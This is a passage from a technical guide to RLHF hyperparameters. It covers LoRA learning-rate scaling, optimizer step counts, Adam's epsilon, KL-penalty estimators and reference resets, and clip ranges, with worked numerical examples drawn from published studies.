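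The learning rate is harder to check in runs that take one optimizer step per rollout batch, as TRL's GRPO trainer does by default. Their probability ratios stay at 1, so the approximate KL and the clip fraction are near zero at any learning rate. With TRL's default β of 0, the KL from the reference model isn't available either. That leaves reward, entropy, response length and the responses themselves, and reading a few dozen responses is probably the best check.

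### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to each weight matrix W:

W′ = W + (α/r)·BA

B has r columns and A has r rows, where the rank r is usually far smaller than the dimensions of W. The scaling factor α is constant. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unmodified model.

LoRA needs a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning, by a factor of about ten in Thinking Machines Lab's tests. The factor was 9.8 in a fit to the best rates for 14 Llama and Qwen models in supervised training. It was also about ten in reinforcement-learning sweeps that trained Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of math problems, with a reward for correct answers. In those sweeps, LoRA reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning even at rank 1, and it tolerated a wider range of rates. In other tests, LoRA did worse when applied only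 to the attention layers, so the factor assumes that it is applied to all layers.

For RLHF, this suggests LoRA rates between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Primer* warns that people often keep their full fine-tuning rate when they switch to LoRA. The logs of such a run resemble the "too low" column above, and a user could easily conclude that LoRA doesn't work. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide with the same title as the original article, explains how to reproduce that article's results in TRL.

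No RLHF experiment with a learned reward model supports the factor of ten. A low-rank adapter probably has enough capacity for this setting, even though a reward-model score can carry more than one bit. At ten bits per response, a million responses carry at most 10 million bits. A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters, and Thinking Machines Lab cites a capacity of 2 bits per parameter, so rank 2 would be enough. The same learning rate may still be unsafe, because a policy that learns faster also exploits the reward model's errors sooner.

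O'Neill and colleagues found a larger factor of about 33, with best rates of 10⁻³ for LoRA and 3 × 10⁻⁵ for full fine-tuning. They tried rates spaced roughly threefold apart, so the ratio could come out as 10, 33 or 100 but nothing in between. Many of their runs were also short, because 5,000 examples in batches of 64 make only 78 steps. LoRA starts slowly because changes to A have almost no effect while B is still close to zero. For runs under roughly 100 steps, Thinking Machines Lab suggests a factor of about 15. A factor of ten is the better starting point for RLHF, since it also held in reinforcement learning.

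*Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that in one common setup the best learning rate for LoRA equals the best rate for full fine-tuning. This needn't contradict the other results, because the effect of a LoRA learning rate depends on α and the initial scale of A. According to Thinking Machines Lab's analysis, doubling the learning rate, doubling the initial values of A and dividing α by four leaves training unchanged, provided Adam's small stabilizing constant is zero. The factor of ten applies to an α of 32 and the standard initialization in Hugging Face's PEFT library. Rank matters less, as the best rate changed by less than a factor of two between ranks 4 and 512.

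### Counting optimizer steps

Configuration files use several batch sizes, and mixing them up changes the run. The 2023 article by Huang and colleagues has a small example. The rollout batch contains 8 responses, which the code splits into 2 mini-batches of 4. Each mini-batch is still too large for memory, so the code processes it as 2 micro-batches of 2 and adds up their gradients before taking a step. Four update epochs therefore process 16 micro-batches but take only 8 optimizer steps. In general,

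optimizer steps = (total responses ÷ rollout batch) × mini-batches × update epochs

Libraries often call a response an episode. Huang and colleagues' summarization runs used 1,000,000 episodes in rollout batches of 512, with one mini-batch per rollout batch and four update epochs, for a total of about 7,812 optimizer steps. With one update epoch, the total would be about 1,953.

Cutting the update epochs from four to one, with no other change, reduces the number of optimizer steps from 7,812 to 1,953, so the policy can't move as far. At a starting learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ with linear decay, a weight that moved in the same direction at every step would travel about 0.012 over 7,812 steps and about 0.003 over 1,953.

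TRL's PPO trainer takes the batch size per GPU, so the number of GPUs can also change the step count. The table uses Hugging Face's benchmark settings (16 responses per GPU and 4 accumulation steps) with four update epochs, a million responses and the same learning rate.

| GPUs | Rollout batch | Optimizer steps | Farthest a weight could travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 62,500 | 0.094 |
| 2 | 128 | 31,250 | 0.047 |
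| 4 | 256 | 15,625 | 0.023 |
| 8 | 512 | 7,812 | 0.012 |

All four runs could come from the same configuration file. The single-GPU run takes eight times as many steps as the eight-GPU run, and each step uses a noisier gradient. Raising its accumulation steps from 4 to 32 restores the batch size of 512, but each step then takes longer. If a paper reports the batch size per GPU but not the number of GPUs, readers can't work out the total batch size.

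### Scaling the rate with the batch

If the batch has to change, the learning rate should change with it. While noise dominates the gradient, averaging over a batch of B responses makes each Adam step more useful in proportion to √B. But a fixed supply of responses yields fewer steps, in proportion to 1/B. Progress per response is then proportional to

learning rate × √B ÷ B = learning rate ÷ √B

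and it stays the same if the learning rate grows with √B. By this rule, a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ for batches of 512 becomes about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ for batches of 64.

In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the rule with GRPO. They trained a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active per token, on 4,853 math problems with eight responses per prompt. They varied the batch size from 64 to 4,096 prompts and used the rule to scale the learning rate from a baseline of 10⁻⁶ at 128 prompts. When plotted against the number of responses used, the accuracy curves nearly coincided for batches of 64 to 1,024 prompts, but no longer did at 2,048.

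The likely reason is that averaging over more prompts adds little once the gradient is mostly signal, so a larger batch wastes responses. Up to a batch size B of 1,024 prompts, the size of the gradient fell almost as fast as 1/√B, as expected when the gradient is mostly noise. Between 2,048 and 4,096 prompts, it fell by 18 percent instead of the 29 percent expected from 1/√B.

Li and colleagues also doubled the batch from 128 to 256 prompts without changing the learning rate. This run needed 67 percent more responses to reach the same accuracy, though the evaluations were far enough apart that the true figure could be nearer 50 percent. The formula above predicts 41 percent. The run also took more hours, even though GPUs generate text more efficiently in large batches. With rescaled learning rates, larger batches reached the target accuracy up to 29 percent sooner on the same hardware.

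In GRPO, the relevant batch size is the number of responses, not prompts. Runs with 128 prompts and 8 responses per prompt learned about as fast per response as runs with 64 prompts and 16 responses per prompt. When a trainer splits the rollout batch into mini-batches, the mini-batch size determines the noise in each step, so the rule should apply to that size. Li and colleagues didn't test this case because they took one step per rollout batch.

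They report a similar pattern for PPO on an internal Tencent model. The rule probably extends to RLHF because it follows from gradient noise, but runs with the same accuracy on math problems may still differ in KL from the reference model. With a learned reward, both the reward and KL curves need checking after a change of batch size.

### Adam's epsilon

Adam divides by √v, so it adds a small constant, usually called epsilon and often set as `eps`, to avoid dividing by zero. This constant is unrelated to the clip range ε. In 2023, Huang and colleagues rebuilt the code behind OpenAI's 2019 RLHF paper in PyTorch and found that PyTorch and TensorFlow add this constant in different places.

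At step t, with β₁ and β₂ as the decay rates of the two running averages, the updates are

PyTorch: learning rate × [m/(1 − β₁ᵗ)] ÷ [√(v/(1 − β₂ᵗ)) + eps]

TensorFlow: learning rate × [√(1 − β₂ᵗ)/(1 − β₁ᵗ)] × m ÷ [√v + eps]

The terms with powers of t correct for both averages starting at zero. Multiplying the top and bottom of the PyTorch formula by √(1 − β₂ᵗ) turns it into the TensorFlow formula, except that eps becomes eps × √(1 − β₂ᵗ). With β₂ = 0.999 and an eps of 10⁻⁵, PyTorch's effective eps is 3.2 × 10⁻⁷ at step 1, about 3 × 10⁻⁶ at step 100 and about 8 × 10⁻⁶ at step 1,000, while TensorFlow's is 10⁻⁵ throughout.

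A smaller eps makes the step larger, especially for weights with small gradients. The table shows how far a weight moves at step 1, as a fraction of the learning rate, when eps is 10⁻⁵.

| Gradient | PyTorch | TensorFlow |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.91 | 0.24 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.09 | 0.003 |

TensorFlow's formula therefore acts like a built-in warm-up, and code that copies OpenAI's learning rate and eps into PyTorch loses it.

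To measure the effect, Huang and colleagues saved the prompts, responses and rewards from OpenAI's original code and trained on exactly those data. They also wrote a PyTorch optimizer that uses TensorFlow's formula. After two epochs of training, the logs showed these values:

| | OpenAI's code (TensorFlow) | PyTorch's Adam | PyTorch with TensorFlow's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate KL | 0.00037 | 0.00237 | 0.00037 |
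| Clip fraction | 0.46% | 2.02% | 0.52% |
| Largest probability ratio | 1.23 | 1.81 | 1.25 |
| Smallest probability ratio | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.73 |

This is strong evidence because the data were identical and changing only the formula removed nearly all of the difference. The typical token's probability changed by about 7 percent with PyTorch's Adam and by less than 3 percent in the original.

With GPT-2, both formulas performed similarly over a whole run. With the larger GPT-2 XL, PyTorch's Adam caused spikes in the score and in the KL from the reference model. The KL reached 17.5 with one seed, against a target of 6. A likely explanation is that larger models have smaller gradients per weight. GPT-2 XL has about twelve times as many parameters as GPT-2, so at the same overall gradient size each weight's gradient is about 3.5 times smaller, which puts more weights in the lower rows of the first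 table.

Current libraries still seem to use PyTorch's Adam formula. TRL's PPO trainer inherits its Adam settings from Transformers, which uses that formula with an eps of 10⁻⁸. With an eps that small, almost every weight moves by nearly the full learning rate at the first step. OpenRLHF, verl, NeMo-RL and open-instruct also run on PyTorch, so they use the same formula unless they substitute their own optimizer. Huang and colleagues' later summarization runs used PyTorch's AdamW with an eps of 10⁻⁵, and most of them succeeded, so TensorFlow's formula isn't necessary for a good result. A few dozen steps of learning-rate warm-up should give similar protection, though Huang and colleagues didn't test this.

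The constant eps belongs in any list of reported settings. Zhou and colleagues measured √v while pretraining a model with 20 million parameters and found averages between about 10⁻⁵ and 9 × 10⁻⁵ in its main layers, so an eps of 10⁻⁵ is not negligible by comparison. Their final pretraining loss barely changed for eps between 10⁻¹² and 10⁻⁶ and got worse at 10⁻⁴, but they didn't repeat this test in RLHF, where large early steps affect later training data.

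### An optimizer comparison with three seeds

Zhou and colleagues also compared optimizers in RLHF that uses a learned reward model, which few recent studies do. They trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for 600 steps with ReMax, a policy-gradient method that has no value model, using batches of 64 prompts and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. The optimizers were Adam and a variant, TR-Adam, which replaces v with a ratio rounded to one of 16 values. They tried three values for β₁ and β₂, keeping the two equal, first with one seed and then with three. The table shows the final reward on held-out prompts, with standard deviations.

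| β₁ = β₂ | Adam, one seed | TR-Adam, one seed | Adam, three seeds | TR-Adam, three seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.788 | 0.825 | 0.802 ± 0.013 | 0.811 ± 0.017 |
| 0.92 | 0.800 | 0.824 | 0.798 ± 0.002 | 0.820 ± 0.005 |
| 0.95 | 0.808 | 0.817 | 0.801 ± 0.015 | 0.835 ± 0.019 |

With one seed, Adam seemed to improve as the decay rates rose, and TR-Adam's lead over Adam seemed to shrink. With three seeds, Adam's average was flat and TR-Adam's lead grew, so tuning the decay rates on the single-seed results would have meant fitting noise.

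TR-Adam had a higher average at all three settings, but Zhou and colleagues don't claim statistical significance. They also tested only one learning rate in RLHF, so a slightly higher rate might give ordinary Adam the same reward. This comparison didn't include the usual defaults, β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999. The results give no reason to change those defaults in RLHF, and they suggest that the decay rates matter less than the seed within the tested range.

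### Moving to another model size

The best evidence on how model size affects the optimal learning rate comes from supervised fine-tuning. O'Neill and colleagues found that a LoRA rate of 10⁻³ was close to optimal from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, for both Qwen3 and Llama models. Using that rate throughout raised the loss by less than 0.01 compared with tuning each case. However, larger models tolerated less of an increase above it. At 3 × 10⁻³, Llama-3.1-8B was no better after fine-tuning than before in 16 runs, while the smallest models stayed stable. It is therefore safer to guess too low on a large model. Thinking Machines Lab's fit differs in part, because its best rates varied with model width, and did so differently for Llama and Qwen.

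There is less evidence from reinforcement learning. Huang and colleagues used a single learning rate for models from 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. It worked in most runs, but that doesn't show that it is the best rate at any size. Li and colleagues caution that their batch-size result applies to one model, task and training stage, and that it needs to be checked again for a new model. The Adam problem grew with model size, so a short test on a small model could miss it.

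The factor of ten for LoRA and the square-root rule are therefore reasonable ways to convert a learning rate that already works, but they can't supply the first rate for a new model and reward model. For full fine-tuning, a short sweep over 10⁻⁶, 3 × 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ covers the usual range, preferably with at least two seeds per rate. Someone should read samples from each run before choosing a rate.

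## Setting the penalty for drifting from the reference model

The KL penalty controls how far the policy can move from the reference model before the penalty outweighs the gain in reward, whereas the learning rate largely controls how fast the policy moves. Configuration files express the penalty as one number, the KL coefficient β, but its effect depends on four other choices: whether β stays fixed or adjusts itself during the run, whether the code subtracts the penalty from the reward or adds it to the loss, which formula estimates the divergence, and whether the run ever replaces the reference model.

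### What β charges the policy

β works as an exchange rate. KL computed with natural logarithms comes in units called nats, and the policy pays β reward points per nat. Whether that is expensive depends on the spread of the scores. On held-out responses, the 1-billion-parameter reward model of Huang and colleagues gave scores with a standard deviation of 1.66 points. At their β of 0.05, a gain of one standard deviation pays for 33 nats of drift. At β = 0.2, the starting value in TRL's first PPO trainer, it pays for only 8. A β copied from a paper therefore means little unless the two reward models have a similar spread.

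In the formula for the optimal policy used to derive DPO, if one response scores one point higher than another, its relative probability is multiplied by e^(1/β), which is about 150 at β = 0.2 and 485 million at β = 0.05. If a reward model overrates some kind of response by one point, a fully converged run at β = 0.05 will strongly favor it even if the reference model hardly ever produced it. Runs at this β probably stay usable because they stop long before the optimum.

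GRPO also changes the weight of the KL penalty relative to the reward, because it divides the scores by the group's standard deviation but leaves the KL term alone. In a group with a standard deviation of 0.3, a β of 0.05 is equivalent to a β of 0.015 with the raw scores. The effective β therefore varies from prompt to prompt.

### Two runs that exploited their reward model

When the penalty for drifting is low, a policy can move far from the reference model and still increase its penalized reward. This happened in the two 1-billion-parameter runs of Huang and colleagues that collapsed. Their penalized reward rose while the policy learned to write text like "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia", because the optimizer was correctly maximizing a flawed reward.

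| KL at the end of the run | Cost at β = 0.05 | Cost at β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.5 points | 10 points |
| 85 | 4.25 points | 17 points |

The 1-billion-parameter reward model's scores on held-out responses ranged from about −5.5 to 8.3, a spread of 13.8 points. At β = 0.2, a KL of 85 would have carried a penalty of 17 points, more than that whole range. The same degenerate text would then have earned a higher total reward than normal summaries only if the reward model scored it far above them. Training might still have found an exploit with a lower KL, so this arithmetic doesn't prove that β = 0.2 would have kept the runs from failing.

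The larger models trained at the same β without this failure, probably because their reward models were better. The smallest reward model agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40 percent of comparisons, while the two larger ones agreed on 73 and 77 percent. A weak reward model needs a larger β or a shorter run than a good one. The scale of the scores doesn't explain why the larger models avoided the failure, because the 6.9-billion-parameter reward model's scores had a wider spread (1.91 points), which made the penalty slightly weaker relative to them.

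A KL of 50 is easier to judge per token. Responses had at most 53 tokens, so the policy gave each token, on geometric average, at least 2.6 times the probability that the reference model gave it. For the run that reached 85, the factor was about 5. Dividing the logged KL by response length makes runs with short and long responses comparable. If KL per token keeps rising along with the score, the samples are worth reading. A logged KL that stays below zero points to a bug, such as leaving the sampling temperature out of the probability calculation.

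### Over-optimization as a curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this failure systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). People are too expensive to consult at every step, so a large "gold" reward model took their place. The researchers trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimized policies against the smaller ones, and tracked the gold score. With d as the square root of the KL from the starting policy, the gold score in reinforcement learning followed

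gold score = d·(a − b·log d)

where a and b depend on the reward model. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.4, the gold score peaks at 1.79 when KL is 20, and falls to 1.54 at a KL of 50 and 1.03 at 85. The score that the optimizer sees keeps rising well past the peak. Larger reward models and more comparison data gave better curves.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" reports that when β was varied, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from the reference model. A larger β stopped the policy earlier on the same curve, much as ending the run early would have done. The paper warns that this finding could be sensitive to hyperparameters. The finding still suggests that the penalty is useful because it limits distance, and that it may not steer the policy towards better responses at a given distance.

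*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) extended this work to repeated rounds of RLHF. In its simulated setting, retraining the reward model between rounds reduced over-optimization. Restarting the policy from the base model each round was robust, while policies started from other points often failed to recover from early over-optimization. Collecting fresh comparisons is therefore another remedy besides tuning β, because they can correct the reward model errors that the policy exploits.

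### Letting a controller choose β

OpenAI's 2019 RLHF code and TRL's first PPO trainer let the user choose a target KL and adjusted β after every batch:

error = clip( KL/target − 1, −0.2, 0.2 )

new β = β × ( 1 + error × batch size ÷ horizon )

The horizon is a constant that sets how fast β adjusts. With a target of 6, a horizon of 10,000 and batches of 512 responses, a measured KL of 12 is twice the target, so the raw error is 1, which clipping reduces to 0.2. The multiplier is 1 + 0.2 × 512 ÷ 10,000 = 1.01024, so β rises by about 1 percent, from 0.2 to 0.202. At that rate, doubling β takes log 2 ÷ log 1.01024, or about 68 batches (about 35,000 responses).

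Because of the clipping, β rises by the same 1 percent per batch whenever KL is above 7.2, whether it is 8 or 60. That is fast enough to correct slow drift over a run of 1,950 batches, but too slow for a spike that develops within 20 batches, during which β rises by only 23 percent. This helps explain how one of the GPT-2 XL runs in the previous section could reach a KL of 17.5 with a target of 6.

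The controller also weakens the penalty at the start of a run. KL begins at zero, below the target, so β falls by about 1 percent per batch. If KL takes 100 batches to reach 4.8, β has dropped from 0.2 to 0.07 by then, just as the policy is starting to change faster.

Batch size has little effect on how many responses the controller needs to double β. With batches of 64, doubling takes 542 batches, but about the same number of responses as with batches of 512. It also takes eight times as many optimizer steps, so the policy has more opportunity to move before β doubles.

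The advantage of an adaptive β is that the user doesn't need to know the scale of the reward model's scores. But how strict the KL target is depends on the length of the response. Six nats is 0.11 per token over a 53-token summary but only 0.012 over a 500-token answer, which is a far tighter limit. A fixed β is easier to reproduce. A report on an adaptive run needs to include the target, the horizon and the logged values of β, because readers can tell little about the later penalty from the starting value alone.

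### Three ways to estimate KL

Exact KL between two language models would require a sum over every possible response, so libraries estimate it from the sampled tokens. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, describe the three common estimators, which code usually calls k1, k2 and k3. With p for the policy's probability of the sampled token and q for the reference model's,

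k1 = log(p/q)

k2 = ½·(log(p/q))²

k3 = q/p − 1 + log(p/q)

Suppose the next token can only be "yes" or "no". The policy gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the reference model gives each 0.5.

| | If "yes" is sampled | If "no" is sampled | Average under the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.470 | −0.916 | 0.193 |
| k2 | 0.110 | 0.420 | 0.172 |
| k3 | 0.095 | 0.584 | 0.193 |

The true KL is 0.193. Both k1 and k3 are unbiased, meaning their averages equal the true value, while k2 underestimates it here. k1 varies most from sample to sample and can be negative. k3 is never negative and varies less, so it is often the best choice for a logged curve. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) caution in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* that k3's variance can become infinite when the two models differ greatly in the tails.

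### Why a good estimate can give a wrong gradient

Training needs the gradient of the KL, and a formula that estimates the KL's value well may have the wrong gradient. KL is an average over tokens that the policy generates, so changing the policy changes both the value computed for each token and how often each token appears. The correct gradient is the sum of these two effects. When the estimate is part of the loss, automatic differentiation on stored samples captures only the first effect. When the estimate is part of the reward, the code treats it as a constant, and the policy gradient captures only the second.

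In the example, the policy's probability of "yes" is the sigmoid of a single parameter, so raising the parameter makes "yes" more likely. With a small increase, the log-probability of "yes" changes at a rate of 0.2 and that of "no" at a rate of −0.8. The correct KL gradient is 0.222, which is positive, so a training step that reduces KL lowers the parameter and moves the policy back towards 50–50.

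| Estimator | Gradient when placed in the loss | Gradient when placed in the reward |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0 | 0.222 |
| k2 | 0.222 | −0.049 |
| k3 | 0.300 | −0.078 |

k1 in the loss has no effect on average. Its gradient is 0.2 for "yes", which appears 80 percent of the time, and −0.8 for "no", which appears 20 percent of the time, and these cancel. A user could set β to any value, see a KL term in the loss, and get random noise instead of a penalty.

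k3 in the reward is worse in this example, because its gradient has the wrong sign. The policy generates "no" less often than the reference model does, so a penalty should encourage "no". k1 does this with a negative value, which acts as a bonus. k3 is positive for both tokens and larger for "no", so it penalizes the token that the policy already neglects. A user who moves the penalty from the loss to the reward should therefore check that the estimator changes from k3 to k1 as well.

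k3 in the loss, the standard GRPO form, pulls in the right direction but with the wrong strength. Tang and Munos show that its average gradient belongs to a different divergence, the KL with the two models swapped. Liu and colleagues compare the factors by which each form multiplies the gradient of a token's log-probability:

| Policy probability ÷ reference probability | Correct factor | Factor for k3 in the loss |
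|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −4.6 | −99 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | −1 |
| 1.05 | 0.049 | 0.048 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 0.99 |

The two are almost identical near the reference model. Far from it, k3 pushes back very weakly on tokens that have become much more likely and too strongly on tokens that have become much less likely. The first problem is more worrying for RLHF, because a policy that exploits its reward model does so by making strange text likely.

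As an extreme example, suppose the policy chooses a whole response at once, and an exploit scores 3 points above normal text but has a reference probability of 10⁻²⁰. With β = 0.2, the correct penalty subtracts 9.2 points from a policy that always uses the exploit, so the optimal policy almost never uses it. Under the swapped divergence, the optimal policy derived by Tang and Munos uses it 93 percent of the time, because that divergence mainly penalizes abandoning normal text and hardly depends on how unlikely the replacement is. Real losses apply k3 to each token, so the penalties add up over a response and the difference is probably smaller.

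### Does the correction matter in practice?

Using the k3 estimate of KL in the loss, instead of the correct gradient, seems to matter little when KL is low. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on math problems with a β of 0.001, and both methods gave about the same reward at each KL. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimizing KL alone, so the policy started far from its reference, the larger model. The correct gradient steadily reduced KL in this second experiment, while k3 in the loss made little progress.

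This contrast may explain why NeMo-RL was slow to adopt the correction. Pan found that its KL fix was Tang and Munos's. The developers first withdrew the fix because it showed no gain, then adopted it a year later. In between, NVIDIA's *An In-depth Walkthrough of GRPO in NeMo RL* still described k3 in the loss, with a related correction off by default to match standard GRPO. The developers adopted the fix because the old gradient was mathematically wrong. The lack of a gain in testing is consistent with that error if the policy stayed close to its reference.

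Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct comparison in *A Comedy of Estimators*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on math problems with k1 and k3, each in the loss and in the reward, at β values from 0.05 to 1. Using k3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every β. Using k1 in the loss was unstable at several values, as expected from a term that only adds noise. Training was stable with k3 in the loss and with k1 in the reward, and k1 in the reward gave the better models. At β = 0.05, its relative advantage for Qwen averaged 6 percent on math tests and 19 percent on college science questions outside the training domain. For Llama, it averaged 16 percent on math and 4 percent on science.

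These experiments used verifiable rewards, and Shah and colleagues couldn't explain the gap by the models' entropy or KL. But the collapse follows from the gradient and doesn't depend on where the score comes from, so the warning against using k3 in the reward should also apply to RLHF.

The correct gradient for a single token is still incomplete, because each token affects which tokens follow and therefore the later KL terms. Putting k1 in the reward accounts for this effect, since each token's advantage reflects later penalties, but applying a k2 loss to each token does not. Liu and colleagues prove that k2 in the loss is equivalent to k1 in the reward, but their proof treats the whole response as a single action. In Tang and Munos's imitation experiment, gradients for the whole response reduced KL faster than the best per-token version.

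Reusing a rollout batch for several optimizer steps introduces another error, because the stored tokens come from an older policy. Multiplying each token's k3 by its probability ratio corrects this. Liu and colleagues and *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* both point out that GRPO implementations usually omit this weight, and NVIDIA left it off by default.

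Even at the first step, when the ratio equals 1, the weight changes the gradient if the code differentiates through the ratio. The weighted term then supplies both missing halves, and in the example its gradient is 0.300 − 0.078 = 0.222. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives this result for k3 in general. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) achieves the same goal by combining the value of k3 with the gradient of k2. If the code treats the ratio as a constant, the gradient stays at 0.300.

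On current evidence, applying the k1 estimator in the reward is the safest choice for RLHF. Shah and colleagues list the verl settings for this as `algorithm.use_kl_in_reward=True` and `algorithm.kl_penalty="kl"`. In OpenRLHF, the user sets the estimator to `k1` and leaves `use_kl_loss` off.

### Refreshing the reference model

Some long runs periodically replace the reference model with the current policy, which resets KL to zero and lets training continue. ProRL, a 2025 method for long reasoning runs, does this, and Liu and colleagues credit the resets with stopping the penalty from hurting performance. *EMA Policy Gradient* instead uses a moving average of the policy as the reference model, so the reference follows the policy gradually.

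With a learned reward model, resetting the reference to the current policy undoes much of the penalty's protection. If each period between resets trains to the optimum, it multiplies each response's probability by a factor proportional to exp(r/β). After n periods, the probability is proportional to the original reference probability × exp(n·r/β), the same as if the run had used β/n from the start. Four such periods at β = 0.2 are therefore equivalent to one at β = 0.05, the value in the collapsed runs. Real periods end before the optimum, so they weaken the protection more slowly.

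Each time the reference model is reset to the current policy during RLHF, the reported KL drops to zero, so the logs understate how far the policy has drifted from the original model. Anyone who resets the reference should keep the original model and occasionally measure KL from it on a few hundred responses. A reset makes more sense when it coincides with a switch to a new reward model trained on comparisons of the current policy's responses.

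### The case for dropping the penalty

Many recent runs set β to zero. Pan read the technical reports of 13 open-weight models with at least 100 billion parameters and found that four had removed the KL term. DAPO, a widely copied 2025 recipe for reasoning models, also drops it.

The argument for removing the penalty is good when rewards are verifiable. A program that compares a final answer with the correct one has few errors for the policy to exploit, so the penalty is less necessary. The penalty also discourages the policy from moving far from its starting point, which learning to reason at length may require. Training without a reference model saves memory (14 gigabytes for a 7-billion-parameter model in 16-bit format) and one forward pass over every response.

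A higher β also lowered accuracy in the math experiments of Shah and colleagues. In a separate test on predicting the inputs and outputs of code, training without a penalty scored higher than training with a β of 0.1. This shows that 0.1 is too large for that task, but not whether 0.001, the value DeepSeek-R1 used, would do any harm.

The penalty can help even with verifiable rewards. Shah and colleagues also trained models asynchronously, using responses from policies up to 20 updates old. Runs without a penalty became unstable, while runs with a β of 0.005 stayed stable with either k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss. In these runs, the penalty compensates for stale data rather than protecting against a flawed reward.

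Most of the case for dropping the penalty doesn't apply to a learned reward model. Such a model has errors, and in runs by Huang and colleagues a policy found them even with a penalty. There is also less need to move far from the reference model, because RLHF usually starts from a model that already answers in roughly the right way. Dropping the penalty still saves memory, but that is not evidence about quality.

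The test scores from the math runs transfer least to RLHF. They measure accuracy on math problems, which is almost exactly what those runs were rewarded for. The RLHF equivalent is the reward model's score, which also rises when the policy produces text without spaces. A higher score at β = 0 could therefore come from either a better model or a collapsed one.

The best argument for β = 0 in RLHF is Gao, Schulman and Hilton's finding that the penalty acted like early stopping. If that holds generally, a run without a penalty can be just as good, provided someone stops it in time. Few default configurations include the judge this requires, which must be independent of the reward model and applied often enough to catch the peak in quality.

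A positive β is therefore the better default for RLHF. A fixed β of 0.05 is a reasonable starting point when the reward model is good and its scores have a standard deviation of one to two points, and 0.2 is safer when the reward model is weak. The final choice should rest on how people or an independent model judge samples from runs at several values of β, ideally compared at the same KL as well as at the end of training. The comparison would also show whether, for a given reward model, the penalty does anything that a shorter run would not.

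## Setting the clip range and averaging the loss

The KL penalty limits how far the policy drifts over a whole run. The clip range ε acts within a single rollout batch, where it removes the incentive to push a token's probability further once it has changed by a set proportion. The rule for averaging the token losses determines how much a long response counts compared with a short one. A third setting, advantage scaling, determines how much each prompt counts. Papers often change all three together, so it can be hard to tell which change produced a gain.

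### What a clip range of 0.2 allows

With ε = 0.2, the clip range for the probability ratio is 0.8 to 1.2. Outside that range, the effect of clipping depends on the sign of the advantage.

| | Ratio below 0.8 | Ratio from 0.8 to 1.2 | Ratio above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | Gradient raises the probability | Gradient raises the probability | No gradient |
| Negative advantage | No gradient | Gradient lowers the probability | Gradient lowers the probability |

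When a token has a negative advantage but has become more likely, the gradient that lowers its probability is proportional to the ratio, so it has no upper limit. The gradient is five times as large at a ratio of 5 as at a ratio of 1, and a few such tokens can dominate a batch. Some code caps the loss in this case with an extra constant, a method usually called dual clipping.

Every ratio starts at 1, so ε has no effect on the first optimizer step on a rollout batch, and its importance depends on how many steps follow. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used 16 steps per batch, so ε could affect the last 15.

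Asynchronous training is an exception, because generation continues while the policy changes. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) trained on responses from policies up to eight updates old, so their ratios differed from 1 even at the first step. Differences between the generation and training software have a similar effect, which a later section covers. The logged clip fraction shows whether ε matters in a given run, since widening the clip range would change nothing if the fraction stays at zero.

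### Raising only the upper limit

A fixed ratio allows very different absolute changes for rare and common tokens. The table shows the probability at which a token with a positive advantage loses its gradient.

| Probability at generation | Upper clip range 0.2 | Upper clip range 0.28 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.0128 |
| 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.128 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 0.90 | no limit (1.08) | no limit (1.152) |

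With an upper clip range of 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.9 can rise to 0.999 within one batch, while a token at 0.01 can gain at most 0.002 before its gradient disappears. If the rare token reached its limit in every batch, it would need 22 batches to reach 0.5, or 16 with an upper range of 0.28.

Yu and colleagues blame this asymmetry for a failure in their early training runs on math problems with verifiable rewards. Entropy fell quickly, and the responses to some prompts became nearly identical. The tokens that hit the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2, which is consistent with this explanation. Their remedy, clip-higher, raises the upper range to 0.28. They left the lower range at 0.2 because widening it would let the probabilities of unlikely tokens fall towards zero, which also reduces variety.

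Clip-higher slowed the drop in entropy, but the evidence that it improves the final model is weaker. Yu and colleagues added their changes one at a time to a GRPO run on Qwen2.5-32B and measured accuracy on AIME 2024, a math competition with 30 problems.

| Change, added to those above it | AIME 2024 accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30 |
| Excluding responses cut off at the length limit | 36 |
| Clip-higher | 38 |
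| Gradual penalty for overlong responses | 41 |
| Token-level loss aggregation | 42 |
| Replacing prompts whose responses are all right or all wrong | 50 |

Clip-higher added 2 points, which is less than one problem is worth. Each score averages 32 attempts per problem, which reduces the noise from sampling answers but not the variation between training runs. The gains also depend on the order in which the changes were added, because each row builds on the earlier ones.

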